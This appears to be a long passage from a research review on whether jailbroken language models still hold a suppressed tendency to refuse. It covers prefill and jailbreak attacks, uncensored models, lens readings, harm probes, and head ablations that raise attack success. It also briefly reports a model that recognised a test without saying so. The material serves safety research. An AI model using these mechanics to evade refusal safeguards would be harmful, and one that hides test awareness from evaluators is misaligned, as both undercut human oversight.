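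The header rarely produced refusals in harmless conversations, so the simplest version of the suggestion that it merely cues a habitual opening fails. The table gives results for the chat version of Gemma-2-9B, which refused at most 1.3% of the time after 500 harmful tokens without the header. The harmful prefills came from four test sets. False alarms are refusals of harmless questions that contain alarming words.

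| Check | Refused or flagged, harmful text | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| New assistant header | 79.2% to 93.6% | 6.2% |
| Asking the model whether its answer was harmful | 95.0% to 99.2% | 20.6% |
| Probe on the header | 99.7% to 100% | 0.4% |

If the model had a habit of reacting to any alarming word, it should have raised many more false alarms. The comparison doesn't rule out a subtler habit, because 500 tokens of instructions for a crime contain far more alarming language than an answer about blowing up a balloon.

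Another reason to doubt that the attack had suppressed the recovered refusal is that a new turn may amount to a new question. Asking Gemma outright whether its answer was harmful worked even better than the header. In the prefill tests, the user's plainly worded request was also still there, and the model normally refuses such requests at the start of a turn, so a new turn restores its ordinary behaviour. This shows that the model could still refuse after 500 tokens of compliance, but it doesn't show that anything in the model was resisting while it continued the harmful text.

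After a jailbreak prompt, the model wrote its first compliant word directly after an assistant header, so the header alone wasn't enough to make it refuse. When the header appears again, the context also contains part of a harmful answer, which is new evidence about what the user wanted. Zhang and colleagues found a corresponding change inside Llama-3.1-8B. Right after the prompt, activations for harmful and harmless conversations overlapped, but activations on inserted headers separated as the answers got longer. If the model detects the harm mainly from its own answer, that detection can't explain the probability on "Sorry" before the answer begins. However, the overlap appeared in a two-dimensional projection, which can hide differences in the full activations.

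They also tracked seven internal features linked to refusal in Gemma-2, on a single harmful prompt. The features were almost inactive throughout the harmful text and became active on the new header. This evidence is only suggestive, because it comes from one prompt and a tool trained on the base model rather than the chat model. It may point to a disposition that has not been triggered, like the fragility of a glass nobody has struck, rather than a masked one, whose effect something is blocking.

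The probe in the table is a linear classifier that reads the header's activations. On held-out conversations, it separated harmful from harmless text more than 99.5% of the time, while probes on an inserted line break or on the last ordinary token did worse. Part of that accuracy may come from differences in style, because all the harmful training texts came from the misaligned GPT model and the harmless ones from two other collections. The prefill tests don't rule this out, because they used text by the same GPT model. The results on jailbreak prompts are better evidence, because the model under attack wrote the harmful text. In those tests, the probe cut the attack success rate on Gemma from above 50% to 2%.

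Even a perfect probe would show only that a model recognizes harm, not that it is disposed to avoid it. In a distilled version of DeepSeek R1, the probe still flagged nearly all the harmful text, but the new header was less effective at restoring refusals. This model seems to recognize harm but do relatively little in response.

### Models trained not to refuse

Some developers fine-tune open models to answer every request, and users call these models *uncensored*. If they still refuse, a safety disposition may have survived the fine-tuning. In *AISA*, Song, Xie and Yin (2026) tested an uncensored version of Llama-3.1-8B on two sets of harmful requests, and a grader rated more than 45% of its answers as refusals or only "slightly helpful". They attribute this to a safety awareness that the model acquired in pretraining.

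The 45% combines refusals, which may reflect a disposition, with slightly helpful answers, which may just be poor ones. Xu and colleagues tested Dolphin, an uncensored version of Llama-2-7B, on one of the same sets of requests, and 90% of its replies contained no refusing phrase. The models and the scoring differ, so this doesn't refute the 45%, but it shows how much may depend on what counts as refusing. Song and colleagues also tested a version of Llama-3.1-8B that its developer had deliberately made unsafe. Its answers averaged only 2.07 on a scale where 5 is full compliance, and reluctance probably wasn't the only reason.

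Even the real refusals among those answers could come from a verbal habit rather than a disposition to avoid harm. Base models already refuse some harmful requests, and fine-tuning for helpfulness may have removed only part of that tendency.

Other refusals by uncensored models come from instructions. To get training examples for Dolphin's expert, Xu and colleagues had to tell the model in its system prompt that it wanted to reject users' requests. *Turning the Spell Around* (2025) gives uncensored models a system prompt that lists kinds of harmful request and requires every refusal to begin with "I am sorry" or "I can't". A model that obeys shows that it can recognise those requests and follow an instruction. The opening words are not evidence of anything else, because the prompt dictated them.

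SafeDecoding worked much less well on Dolphin, an uncensored model, than on Vicuna. Under DeepInception, Dolphin's attack success rate stayed at 100%, whereas Vicuna's fell from 100% to 0%. So SafeDecoding needs a starting model that already has some tendency to refuse, which counts against the idea that fine-tuning the expert creates the refusals from nothing. But uncensoring would weaken a verbal habit of refusing as surely as a disposition to avoid harm, so we would expect the failure on Dolphin in either case.

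Song and colleagues also say their defence "amplifies an existing preference". It computes a risk score from probes on 16 of the model's attention heads. At moderate scores it shifts the logits towards a refusal, and at scores of 0.85 or more it forces a refusal that the developers wrote in advance. The risk score depends on information inside the model, but in the most dangerous cases the refusal reflects the developers' preference rather than the model's.

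### Leaving instead of refusing

All the evidence so far involves familiar refusal words or a classifier's reading of the activations. *The LLM Has Left The Chat* (Ensign, Sleight and Fish, 2025) studies a different response, which is leaving the conversation. Depending on the version, a model could leave by calling a tool, writing a set phrase or answering a question about whether it wanted to continue.

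Researchers tested jailbreaks on two Alibaba models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. They began each conversation with a jailbreak and a reply that accepted it, then added one of 1,630 test prompts, of which 1,460 asked for something harmful. Jailbreaks tended to lower the refusal rate but raise the rate of leaving the conversation. The models left without refusing in 0% to 2% of cases without a jailbreak, and in up to 34% with one. In Qwen3-8B, removing the internal direction that controls refusal also raised the rate of leaving without refusing, from 3% to as much as 31%, though only for some ways of leaving.

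The 34% is an estimate. A model that calls the exit tool may write nothing else, so nobody can tell whether it would have refused. Ensign and colleagues therefore measured refusals in separate runs without an exit and, for each prompt, multiplied the chance of not refusing by the chance of leaving. If a model refused a prompt in half of the runs without an exit and left in half of the runs with one, the estimated rate of leaving without refusing would be 25%. But if it left exactly when it would otherwise have refused, the true rate would be 0%. The risk of error is smallest where a jailbreak had almost eliminated refusals, because nearly every exit must then have happened without a refusal.

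Why the models left is less clear. They sometimes left when a user asked for harmless role-play, perhaps because role-play is common in jailbreaks. Qwen2.5-7B also left over disgusting topics and after users corrected its mistakes. The jailbreak text may therefore have caused many of the exits, whatever the user asked for next. The results also varied with the method. Qwen2.5-7B hardly ever used the tool or the set phrase, except under one jailbreak. The question about continuing came after the reply and mentioned feeling "disrespected, upset, uncomfortable", so it has the same weakness as a new assistant header.

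As a control, Ensign and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B a tool that only produced a random word, but the model used it to avoid answering. This makes it harder to distinguish leaving from refusing, but it also makes refusal look less dependent on particular words, since the model declined by using an unrelated tool.

The exits are harder to explain as a lexical habit than any of the other results. Such a habit can account for the stock refusals that return under SafeDecoding or at a new turn, and for those that survive uncensoring. But a tendency to begin with "Sorry" after alarming words can't produce a tool call, and it doesn't explain why exits become more common as refusals become rarer. Defenders of the lexical-habit reading would have to appeal to a broader association, perhaps between unpleasant conversations and ending them, which would no longer be a habit of wording.

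That broader association may not be a safety disposition either. An experimenter could test this by putting harmless requests after the same jailbreaks. If the models left the conversation just as often, they would be reacting to the jailbreak rather than the harm. If they left much more often when the request was harmful, that would be the first good behavioural evidence for a latent disposition from outside refusal wording. The experimenter would still have to connect the exits with the leftover probability on "Sorry", which Ensign and colleagues didn't measure. If a single disposition causes both, the model should, under any one jailbreak, leave most often on the requests where refusal tokens have the most leftover probability.

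## Reading refusal words from the middle layers

On the latent-disposition reading, something inside a jailbroken model raises the probability of refusing, and the attack then lowers it again. The final probabilities show only the net effect. But every layer adds to the same residual stream, so researchers can calculate from a middle layer which word the model would write if the remaining layers added nothing.

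### The logit lens and the tuned lens

A writer known as nostalgebraist introduced the *logit lens* in 2020. Let h_ℓ be the residual stream vector after layer ℓ at one token position. After the last layer, the model normalises its vector, which brings the numbers to a standard scale, then multiplies it by the output matrix W to get one logit per token. The logit lens does the same to the vector from an earlier layer:

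p_ℓ(v) = softmax(W · Norm(h_ℓ))_v

The final vector is h_ℓ plus everything later layers add, so the lens in effect sets those later updates to zero, as *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) explains. A model with 32 layers yields 32 distributions, so a researcher can plot the probability of "Sorry" against depth.

Nothing in training requires a middle layer to store information in a form that the output matrix can read. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that the logit lens gave implausible predictions for some older models. On one passage, its readings of GPT-Neo-2.7B made no sense before layer 21. The *tuned lens* first applies a trained correction, which consists of a matrix A_ℓ and a vector b_ℓ for each layer:

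p_ℓ(v) = softmax(W · Norm(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ))_v

Training keeps the model fixed and adjusts only A_ℓ and b_ℓ to minimize the KL divergence between the lens's distribution and the model's final distribution.

The logit lens shows which words a middle-layer activation would produce if decoded directly, while the tuned lens predicts the final output using any helpful information in the activation. If a middle layer represents that the request is about a bomb, and such requests usually end in refusals, the tuned lens can give a high probability to the refusal's opening "I" before the model has done anything to produce that word.

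### What a suppressed refusal should look like

If an attack suppresses a refusal that has begun to form, the probability of refusal words should rise in the middle layers and then fall, whereas it should stay flat if no refusal began. A habit of apologising after alarming words could produce the same rise and fall as a safety disposition, so a lens can help to show whether a refusal started but not why.

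As at the output, "Sorry" can lose probability from one layer to the next because the logit of "Sure" has risen, even if the logit of "Sorry" stays the same. A fall in probability therefore doesn't always mean that something lowered the word's logit.

*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B with a special marker token for hazardous subjects. At layer 45 of 48, adding the marker to a biology question lowered the logit of "Sorry" by 5.5 and that of "Cannot" by 4.7, and raised that of "virus" by 2.5. A drop of 5.5 makes a word about 245 times less likely relative to a word whose logit stays the same. When the marker appeared in fine-tuning but not in pretraining, "Cannot" still fell by 4.2 but "virus" hardly moved. Lowering refusal words and raising hazardous content are therefore separate effects, at least in this model.

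A flat line can also mislead, because a hundredfold rise in probability, from 0.001% to 0.1%, is too small to see on a plot that runs from 0 to 1.

### Hazardous questions with a letter for an answer

The most detailed study of refusal words by layer, by Epifantsev and colleagues, compares two question formats rather than using a conventional jailbreak. The researchers took 3,668 multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security from the WMDP benchmark and gave them to Llama-3.1-8B, a chat model from 2024, and Qwen3-8B, from 2025. Each model had to answer with a letter when it was shown the four options, and answered freely when they were removed.

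A question counted as *majority-refused* if Llama refused it in at least six of ten sampled open-ended answers. When the same questions came with answer options, the models almost never refused. They chose the correct letter about as often on questions they usually refused in open-ended form as on questions they never refused.

Epifantsev and colleagues trained one tuned lens on open-ended prompts and another on multiple-choice prompts to see what happened inside the models. They read each lens at the last token of the prompt and treated "I" as the start of a refusal for Llama, and "I" or "As" for Qwen.

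| What changes | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal opening builds up (open-ended) | Layers 11–25 | Layers 16–35 |
| Correct letter rises (multiple-choice) | Layers 15–18 | Layers 22–25 |

In the open-ended form, the probability of a refusal opening rose gradually through the layers, and it rose further on questions the model refused most of the time than on questions it never refused. In the multiple-choice form, the probability stayed near zero at every layer for both groups.

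The flat line is weaker evidence than it looks, because the multiple-choice lens was trained on prompts whose final answer was nearly always a letter. A lens that ignored the activations and always output the average final distribution would also put almost no probability on "I". The open-ended result doesn't have this problem, because it used the same lens for both groups of questions, so the difference between them must come from the activations. Applying the open-ended lens or the plain logit lens to the multiple-choice prompts would be a fairer test.

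A second measurement doesn't use the lens. The refusal direction is the difference between a model's average activations on prompts it refuses and on prompts it answers. Epifantsev and colleagues measured how closely Llama's activations at layer 11 aligned with this direction. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.

| Prompts | Cosine similarity with the refusal direction |
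|---|---|
| Harmful reference prompts | 0.34 |
| Majority-refused questions, open-ended | 0.11 to 0.12 |
| The same questions, multiple-choice | 0.035 to 0.038 |
| Harmless prompts | 0.03 |

The reported gap between the two question formats is roughly threefold. Measured from the harmless baseline, the gap is about thirteenfold, since the open-ended questions are about 0.085 above the baseline and the multiple-choice ones about 0.0065. In Qwen3-8B, the order was the same but all the values were close to zero, and one of the two groups of refused questions had only 27 items.

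The instruction to answer with a letter caused most of the change. When Llama saw the options without this instruction, the refusal opening had a probability of about 0.5 on 154 majority-refused questions. Telling the model that this was a multiple-choice question left the probability between 0.34 and 0.52, but asking for only a letter reduced it to about 0.05. Three wordings of the instruction had similar effects, and placing it in the system prompt or the user's message made no difference.

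### Suppressed, or never started

Epifantsev and colleagues argue that choosing a letter competes with refusing. To test this, they looked for the *attention heads* that most raise the logits of A, B, C and D. Each layer's attention update is the sum of its heads' contributions, so they could put each contribution through the logit lens separately. They then removed the ten heads in Llama that raised the letters most and measured the effect on majority-refused questions that hadn't been used to choose the heads.

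The probability of the correct letter fell from about 0.77 to 0.64 or 0.65, and the probability of the refusal opening rose from between 0.007 and 0.008 to about 0.05. Removing ten random heads from the same layers changed little. In Qwen3-8B, the letter's probability was much harder to lower, and the refusal opening stayed near zero. The refusal opening also did not return in Llama when the system prompt demanded a letter.

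The rise in Llama could occur without a refusal hidden beneath the letter, because the researchers selected these heads for raising the letters' logits, and lowering those logits raises the probability of every other token. Suppose the four letters together started with 97.3% of the probability, an invented but plausible figure, and removing the heads only lowered each letter's logit by 2.1. The combined probability of all other tokens would then rise from 2.7% to about 18%.

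| Token | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct letter | 77.0% | 64.4% |
| Three wrong letters | 20.3% | 16.9% |
| Refusal opening | 0.75% | 5.1% |
| Everything else | 2.0% | 13.6% |

Lowering the letters' logits reproduces both published changes without releasing any refusal process. Removing random heads can't rule out this explanation, because it doesn't lower those logits in the same way. A better control would be to measure an ordinary opening such as "The", which begins 31.2% of Llama's open-ended answers that aren't refusals. If "The" also became nearly seven times as likely, the change would have nothing to do with refusing.

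The order of the layers is also evidence against a suppressed refusal. The ablated heads are in roughly layers 24 to 31, and a layer can affect only later layers, so removing those heads can't restart a process that would normally begin at layer 11. Anything that came back was either already present at a low level or came from the last few layers. Llama's activations were also close to the harmless baseline at layer 11, before the letter began to rise at layer 15. It seems more likely that the instruction prevented most of the refusal from starting than that the choice of a letter stopped it midway.

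Removing the refusal direction could have helped settle this, but the published test measured the wrong quantity. Epifantsev and colleagues found that removing the direction barely changed the probability of the correct letter. That would be true even if the direction produced all of the remaining refusal probability, because the letter could gain at most 0.007 from it. Measuring whether the refusal probability fell would be more informative.

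So letter-forcing resembles a fink more than a mask, since the basis of the refusal seems to be missing when the model is asked the question. But this conclusion depends on looking for refusal in the word "I" and along one direction, and a model can withhold help without using any refusal words.

In preliminary work published in *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model, 129 questions with two options each. The model answered all of them correctly, but its accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance, when they added a statement that the user intended harm. A feature linked to refusing interacted with others that detect harm, which reduced attention to the correct option. Steering against the refusal feature alone raised accuracy to 93%.

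A lens that tracked only "I" or "Sorry" could have missed this. Llama had no similar loss of accuracy on the questions it usually refused, which supports the view that its refusal never started. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the WMDP questions didn't state any harmful intent.

### When "sorry" takes the lead

Howard and colleagues used the plain logit lens to track the word "sorry" through the 28 layers of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in 17 refusals, all of which began "I'm sorry, but I". "Sorry" never ranked first before layer 22. It ranked first in 14 of the 17 refusals at layer 22 and in all 17 by layer 23. The word that begins the actual refusal, such as "cannot", ranked first in 10 cases at layer 22 and in 15 at the last layer.

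Howard and colleagues warn that the layer 22 result "does not identify a causal refusal decision point". The model has already written "I'm" when it reaches "sorry", so the lens may show only how it completes a familiar phrase. An apology for a late reply might show the same timing.

They also found that a linear classifier could use the last token of the prompt to predict whether the model would refuse. Across seven models, its AUC was between 0.992 and 0.996. For Qwen2.5-7B, the classifier they selected also read layer 22, so this result shows that the refusal was predictable earlier in the text, but not that it formed earlier in the network.

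These results are compatible with the build-up from layer 11 in Llama, because the two measurements differ in almost every way. Epifantsev and colleagues used a tuned lens, which can pick up early signs of a refusal, and looked for "I" before the reply began. Howard and colleagues used a plain lens on a later word in another model. Neither number is the depth at which refusal is determined in language models generally.

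### Falls that aren't defeats

Refusal words can also drop in rank in the late layers of a model that goes on to refuse. In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) examined reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek R1, which usually begin with "Okay" or "Alright" whether or not they refuse. They applied the logit lens to the first generated token and compared harmful requests that the model eventually refused with ones it answered. In both groups, "I" and "Sorry" fell in the late layers while "Okay" and "Alright" rose.

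In an example from Yang and colleagues, "Okay" had a probability of 0.55 at the last layer, "Alright" had 0.45, and "I", in third place, had a probability that rounded to 0.00. Anyone measuring residual refusal probability there would find almost none. Yet when they forced the reply to begin with the word "Safety", the attack success rate on a set of harmful requests fell from 37.4% to 4.5% in the 8-billion-parameter model, and from 49.2% to 20.1% in the 7-billion-parameter one.

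The late-layer fall in the probability of refusal words seems to come from how these models begin reasoning. It also happens when the model goes on to refuse, so it can't serve as evidence that a disposition to refuse was defeated. A rise followed by a fall under a jailbreak would be stronger evidence if the same words did not fall in successful refusals, and if they rose less when the same wrapper contained a harmless request.

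None of these studies traced refusal words through the layers under an ordinary jailbreak. Hoffend (2025), a student writing on a forum, studied jailbreaks in the 80-layer Llama-3.1-70B, but measured distances between activations rather than tracing refusal words. He compared each prompt with a benign version of it, and measured how much further apart their activations were than those of the benign version and its paraphrase. For plain harmful requests, this difference peaked at layers 75 to 77 and had fallen by 6% to 13% at the output. For 60 jailbreaks, it peaked at layer 66 and then fell by 51%.

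This might mean that the model recognises an attack and then overrides that recognition, but the experiment is exploratory. Hoffend points out that it included no harmless requests in jailbreak formatting. In one published example, the "benign" prompt asks how to break into a car and the jailbreak asks the same question after a fake system message, so the distance between them reflects the fake message rather than a difference in harm. Only one of the 300 prompts showed suppression by Hoffend's threshold.

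### Words, positions and newer readouts

A lens reading also depends on which token the researcher reads. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* searched for the activations that best explain why a jailbreak works. In early layers, these were mostly at the words of the request. By the middle layers, more were at the fixed tokens that follow the request, although some remained at punctuation inside it. A lens at the last prompt token can therefore miss a signal that is still at an earlier token.

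Single tokens are also poor stand-ins for meanings. The concept of danger might be active in a middle layer without raising the probability of "Sorry", and "I" is as ambiguous there as it is at the output. *the logit lens zoo* (mischief, 2026), an overview of lens variants, loosely defines a lens as something that turns activations into readable and "maybe causally relevant" output. The "maybe" is needed because a word can be readable at some layer without affecting the reply.

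Newer tools try to read more than the next word. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, look for concepts that a model is ready to put into words even if they don't appear in its output. Their *Jacobian lens* measures how small changes in an activation affect later computation, and averages these derivatives over many token positions. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some positions add enough noise to corrupt this average. Their improved version groups similar activations and largely discards the groups that give poor readings.

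Other methods translate an activation into sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one model to describe an activation in text and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. The training rewards accurate reconstruction but doesn't directly reward faithful descriptions. Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model recognised a test but didn't say so. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, argues that monitoring activations directly has become more urgent because more capable models may do more of their thinking without putting it into words.

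## Whether the model still registers harm while it complies

A lens that tracks refusal words can miss a model's recognition of harm, so researchers also look for it with *probes*, simple classifiers trained on a model's activations. If a probe still detects harm while a jailbroken model complies, that recognition might keep some probability on "Sorry". But a probe can succeed for reasons that have little to do with harm. Also, some studies that seem to contradict each other measured activations at different tokens.

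### How a linear probe works

To train a harm probe, researchers run the model on harmful and harmless prompts and save the residual stream vector h at one layer and one token, often the last token of the prompt. They then choose a vector w and a number b so that

P(harmful | h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

is close to 1 for the harmful prompts and close to 0 for the harmless ones. The model itself doesn't change. A simpler method takes the difference between the two groups' average activations, as for the refusal direction, and scores a prompt by how far its activation lies along it.

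A linear probe's high accuracy on its training prompts means little. Activations in an eight-billion-parameter model typically have about 4,000 dimensions, and when there are fewer prompts than dimensions, a probe can almost always separate them perfectly, even if the labels are random. High accuracy on new prompts shows that something in the activations differs consistently between the two sets, though it doesn't show what.

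An accurate probe shows that the model contains information about harm, but not that the model uses that information or cares about harm. To show that the model uses it, as harm-guided choice requires, an experimenter has to intervene. Even then, the model may not be using the information to avoid harm, since it also needs to represent what a poison does in order to write accurate instructions for using it.

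### Checking what the probe has learned

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) tested probes that identify parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model from 2018. Their *control task* assigned each word a random part of speech and used the same one wherever the word appeared. ELMo couldn't have learned these labels, so a probe could get them right only by memorising which label went with which word. They defined *selectivity* as a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

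| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The neural network was barely better at the real task and much better at memorising, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task hardly resembles language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but it always has the same label in the control task, so the best possible probe would simply memorise the labels.

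Harm probes need a different control, because each label applies to a whole prompt. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the idea to check whether a probe relies on a token's position. It gives all activations from the same position one random label, so a probe can predict the label only from position. A similar control could give each jailbreak template a random label. If a probe can learn these labels about as well as it learns harmfulness, its harmfulness predictions may rely on the templates.

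A probe can have high selectivity without detecting harm. Activations also encode topics and alarming words, and a probe that relied on those could pass a control task with random labels. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, therefore goes too far, in the case of harm, when it treats high selectivity as a sign that the model's activations encode the property in question. As with output probabilities, the best protection is closely matched prompts. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, had ChatGPT rewrite each harmful question as a harmless one while keeping most of its words and structure. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, took their refusals from harmful requests and their ordinary answers from general conversations, so their probe could do well by distinguishing crime from everyday topics.

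Probes can also learn features specific to particular attacks. In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) trained probes on 10,800 jailbreak attempts to predict which would succeed. When the probes were trained and tested on the same 35 attack methods, their accuracy was above 80% in three of the five models and at least about 70% in the other two. On a method left out of training, accuracy was typically below 70% and often worse than guessing. These probes predicted success rather than harm, but a harm probe trained on a few kinds of attack could also fail on new kinds.

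### Harm at one token, refusal at another

Chat software adds a few fixed tokens after the user's message to mark the end of the turn. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) noticed that models refused harmful requests much less often when these tokens were missing. They therefore compared activations at the last token of the instruction with activations at the last token of the whole prompt.

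The researchers used plain instructions without jailbreaks. They defined one cluster from the model's activations on harmful instructions it refused, and another from its activations on harmless instructions it accepted. Then they checked which cluster the activations resembled when the model accepted a harmful instruction or refused a harmless one.

| Instruction | Closer cluster at the last instruction token | Closer cluster at the last prompt token |
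|---|---|---|
| Harmful but accepted | Harmful | Accepted |
| Harmless but refused | Harmless | Refused |

At the end of the instruction, the activations grouped by whether the instruction was harmful, and a few tokens later they grouped by whether the model would refuse or comply. So when a model accepted a harmful instruction, it had often registered the harm. The wrongly refused instructions are better evidence for the reading that refusal is a lexical habit, because the model refused requests that its activations grouped with harmless ones.

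Zhao and colleagues raise an objection to their own result, which is that the later token might also reflect harmfulness, with the model changing its mind and misjudging the request. To test this, they asked the model whether an instruction could cause harm and told it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. This reverses the usual link between harm and words of refusal. They use a cake and a bomb as examples to illustrate the results.

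| Instruction | Original answer | With the refusal direction added | With the harmfulness direction changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | No | No | Certainly (added) |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | No | No (subtracted) |

Adding the refusal direction made the model answer that making a bomb could not cause harm. This absurd answer makes sense if the direction promotes words like "No" regardless of context. The harmfulness direction can't simply promote agreeable words, because adding it to harmless instructions made models refuse them. Its effect on the words depended on the question, as we would expect if it changed the model's assessment of how harmful the instruction was. This is evidence that the model uses the harmfulness direction as well as containing it. The fixed answers matter, however. When asked on a forum what would happen without them, one of the researchers replied that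 steering could give mixed results, with the model sometimes ignoring the question and refusing to answer.

Zhao and colleagues found that jailbreaks weakened the refusal signal overall, while the harmfulness signal stayed strong for some kinds of attack. A detector based on Qwen2's own harmfulness signal correctly classified 75% of jailbreaks that used persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier. Fine-tuning models to accept harmful instructions also left the harmfulness signal largely unchanged.

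### Whether jailbreaks make a request look harmless

Ball and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They tested 25 kinds of jailbreak on four chat models from 2023 and 2024 and found that successful jailbreaks noticeably reduced the harmfulness signal in most of the models. The reduction was largest in Vicuna-13B and much smaller in MPT-7B.

But Ball and colleagues took their harmfulness direction from the token that marks the end of the instruction, where Zhao and colleagues found a refusal signal rather than a harmfulness signal. The measured drop may therefore partly reflect a weaker refusal signal. Ball and colleagues knew of this possibility from Arditi and colleagues' work, so they repeated the analysis with a direction averaged over all the instruction's tokens. The reductions persisted, though they were smaller in every model except MPT-7B.

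The size of the reduction also wasn't clearly related to success. The jailbreaks called "distractors" and "poems" tended to reduce the signal most, yet "poems" succeeded only 32.67% of the time on Vicuna-13B. On Qwen1.5-14B, another attack reduced the signal less but succeeded 96.88% of the time. If jailbreaks worked mainly by hiding the harm, those that hid it best should have succeeded most often. Ball and colleagues call their evidence correlational and suggest that some attacks may instead strengthen the model's tendency to follow instructions.

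*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured both signals in the same model, each at the token Zhao and colleagues recommend. The table shows successful attacks on Llama-3.1-8B at layer 27 of 32.

| Attack | Harmfulness signal | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|
| DAN (assigns a persona) | Active | Suppressed |
| PAIR (rewords the request) | Suppressed | Active |
| CodeAttack (hides the request in code) | Suppressed | Suppressed |

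So the disagreement arises partly because people study different attacks. Zhao and colleagues' account fits DAN, but PAIR and CodeAttack do lower the model's harm signal. With PAIR, the low signal may even be accurate, because rewording can remove some of the harm the text expresses.

The PAIR result is also hard to reconcile with Chua and colleagues' own conclusion that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction. In the PAIR attacks, the signal was active just before the reply, and the model complied anyway. Either the later layers overrode it, or this direction measures something other than a readiness to refuse. Chua and colleagues found the direction using prompts from the same two sources that Yin, Leong and colleagues used, so it could partly reflect the prompts' topic.

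In this model, the harmfulness and refusal directions nearly coincide around layer 12 and are close to perpendicular at layer 27, so a researcher who measures only a middle layer may be unable to tell a model that recognises harm from one that is about to refuse.

Chua and colleagues then looked at the first 32 tokens of the reply. The harmfulness signal was about as strong under DAN and PAIR as in other harmful text, and moderate under CodeAttack. They measured each attack at the token where its signal peaked, which makes a signal easier to find. As with the probe on inserted assistant headers, this signal appears too late to explain the probability on "Sorry".

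### Attention heads that respond to the attack

A single direction may hide differences between a model's components. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (Yin, Han and Li, 2026) measured how much each attention head in the early and middle layers of Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct contributed to the refusal direction. It compared harmless requests, refused harmful requests and successful jailbreaks of the same harmful requests. Only 378 jailbreak pairs for Llama-2 and 176 for Llama-3 met the study's criteria, out of about 10,000 attack samples.

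In each model, about 20 heads contributed to the refusal direction on plain harmful requests but much less under attack. Lowering the contributions of eight of them raised the attack success rate on plain harmful requests from about 0% to 95.0% in Llama-3 and 81.6% in Llama-2. Doing the same to about 20 random heads gave rates of 4.0% and 10.2%. Another 17 heads in Llama-3 and 19 in Llama-2 contributed more under attack than on plain harmful requests. Yin, Han and Li call these heads "safety-aligned" and argue that they sustain a representation of harm that the attack does not remove.

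The evidence that these heads track harm is weak. Yin, Han and Li traced the heads' activity back to individual tokens and found that the words of the harmful request contributed little in both groups, with medians within 0.15 standard deviations of zero. The attack template contributed much more, about −1.5 standard deviations to the suppressed heads and +1.5 to the others. The "safety-aligned" heads therefore seem to respond mainly to the template. The analysis did not include harmless requests in the same templates, and those requests might have activated these heads just as strongly.

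Removing them reduced the average activity of middle-layer heads by 18% in Llama-2 and 14% in Llama-3. This average ignores sign, so it counts activity that opposes refusal as well as activity that supports it. A surviving harm signal might be easier to find in the 80 heads in Llama-3 and 43 in Llama-2 that distinguished harmful from harmless requests and changed little under attack. The paper gives these heads much less attention, although its detector draws on a broad set of such components. The Llama-3 version of this detector averaged 0.888 across ten benchmarks, slightly above the 0.880 of WildGuard, a dedicated classifier. This shows that useful information survives many attacks, but some of it may be about the attack itself.

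### A high score on the harmful words

Doda (2026), in *Before the Last Token*, used only plain prompts to train probes on the last prompt token in three chat models. The Llama-3.1-8B probe detected 95.0% of new harmful requests, but only 72.2% (650 of 900) when the same kind of request was inside a jailbreak template.

Doda could locate the original request word for word in 87 of those 250 and applied the same probe to every token of it. The highest score within the request averaged 0.998, while the score at the last prompt token averaged 0.174. Results on harmless prompts greatly weaken this apparent evidence that the model registered the harm as it read the request but no longer did by the end of the prompt.

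| Prompts given to Llama-3.1-8B | Average highest score | Average score at the last token |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 0.999 | 0.929 |
| Missed jailbreaks | 0.998 | 0.174 |
| Harmless questions that resemble harmful ones | 0.998 | 0.229 |

The harmless questions have nearly the same pattern as the missed jailbreaks. (For the harmless questions, the highest score can come from anywhere in the prompt, rather than from a harmful request.) In all three models, every harmless question had at least one token that the probe classified as harmful. Researchers trained the probe only on last tokens, so its scores elsewhere may mean little, and an alarming word might be enough to produce a high score. The jailbreaks' low scores at the end are partly due to selection, since Doda looked only at jailbreaks that the probe had missed there.

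Even at the last token, where it should work best, the Llama probe flagged 23.0% of the harmless questions. The probes for Mistral-7B and OLMo3-7B flagged 32.5% and 36.0%. Doda calls the readout "shortcut-like" because it detected jailbreaks mainly when the activation still resembled that of a plain harmful prompt.

A method that uses the order of the tokens did better. Doda fitted one statistical model to how activations change over the course of a harmful prompt and another to how they change over a harmless one, then checked which fitted each new prompt better. This caught 236 of the 250 jailbreaks that the Llama probe had missed and flagged only 9.5% of the harmless questions. So the last token evidently doesn't hold all the useful information in a form the probe can use. But the harmless questions weren't in jailbreak templates, so this method could also be detecting the templates.

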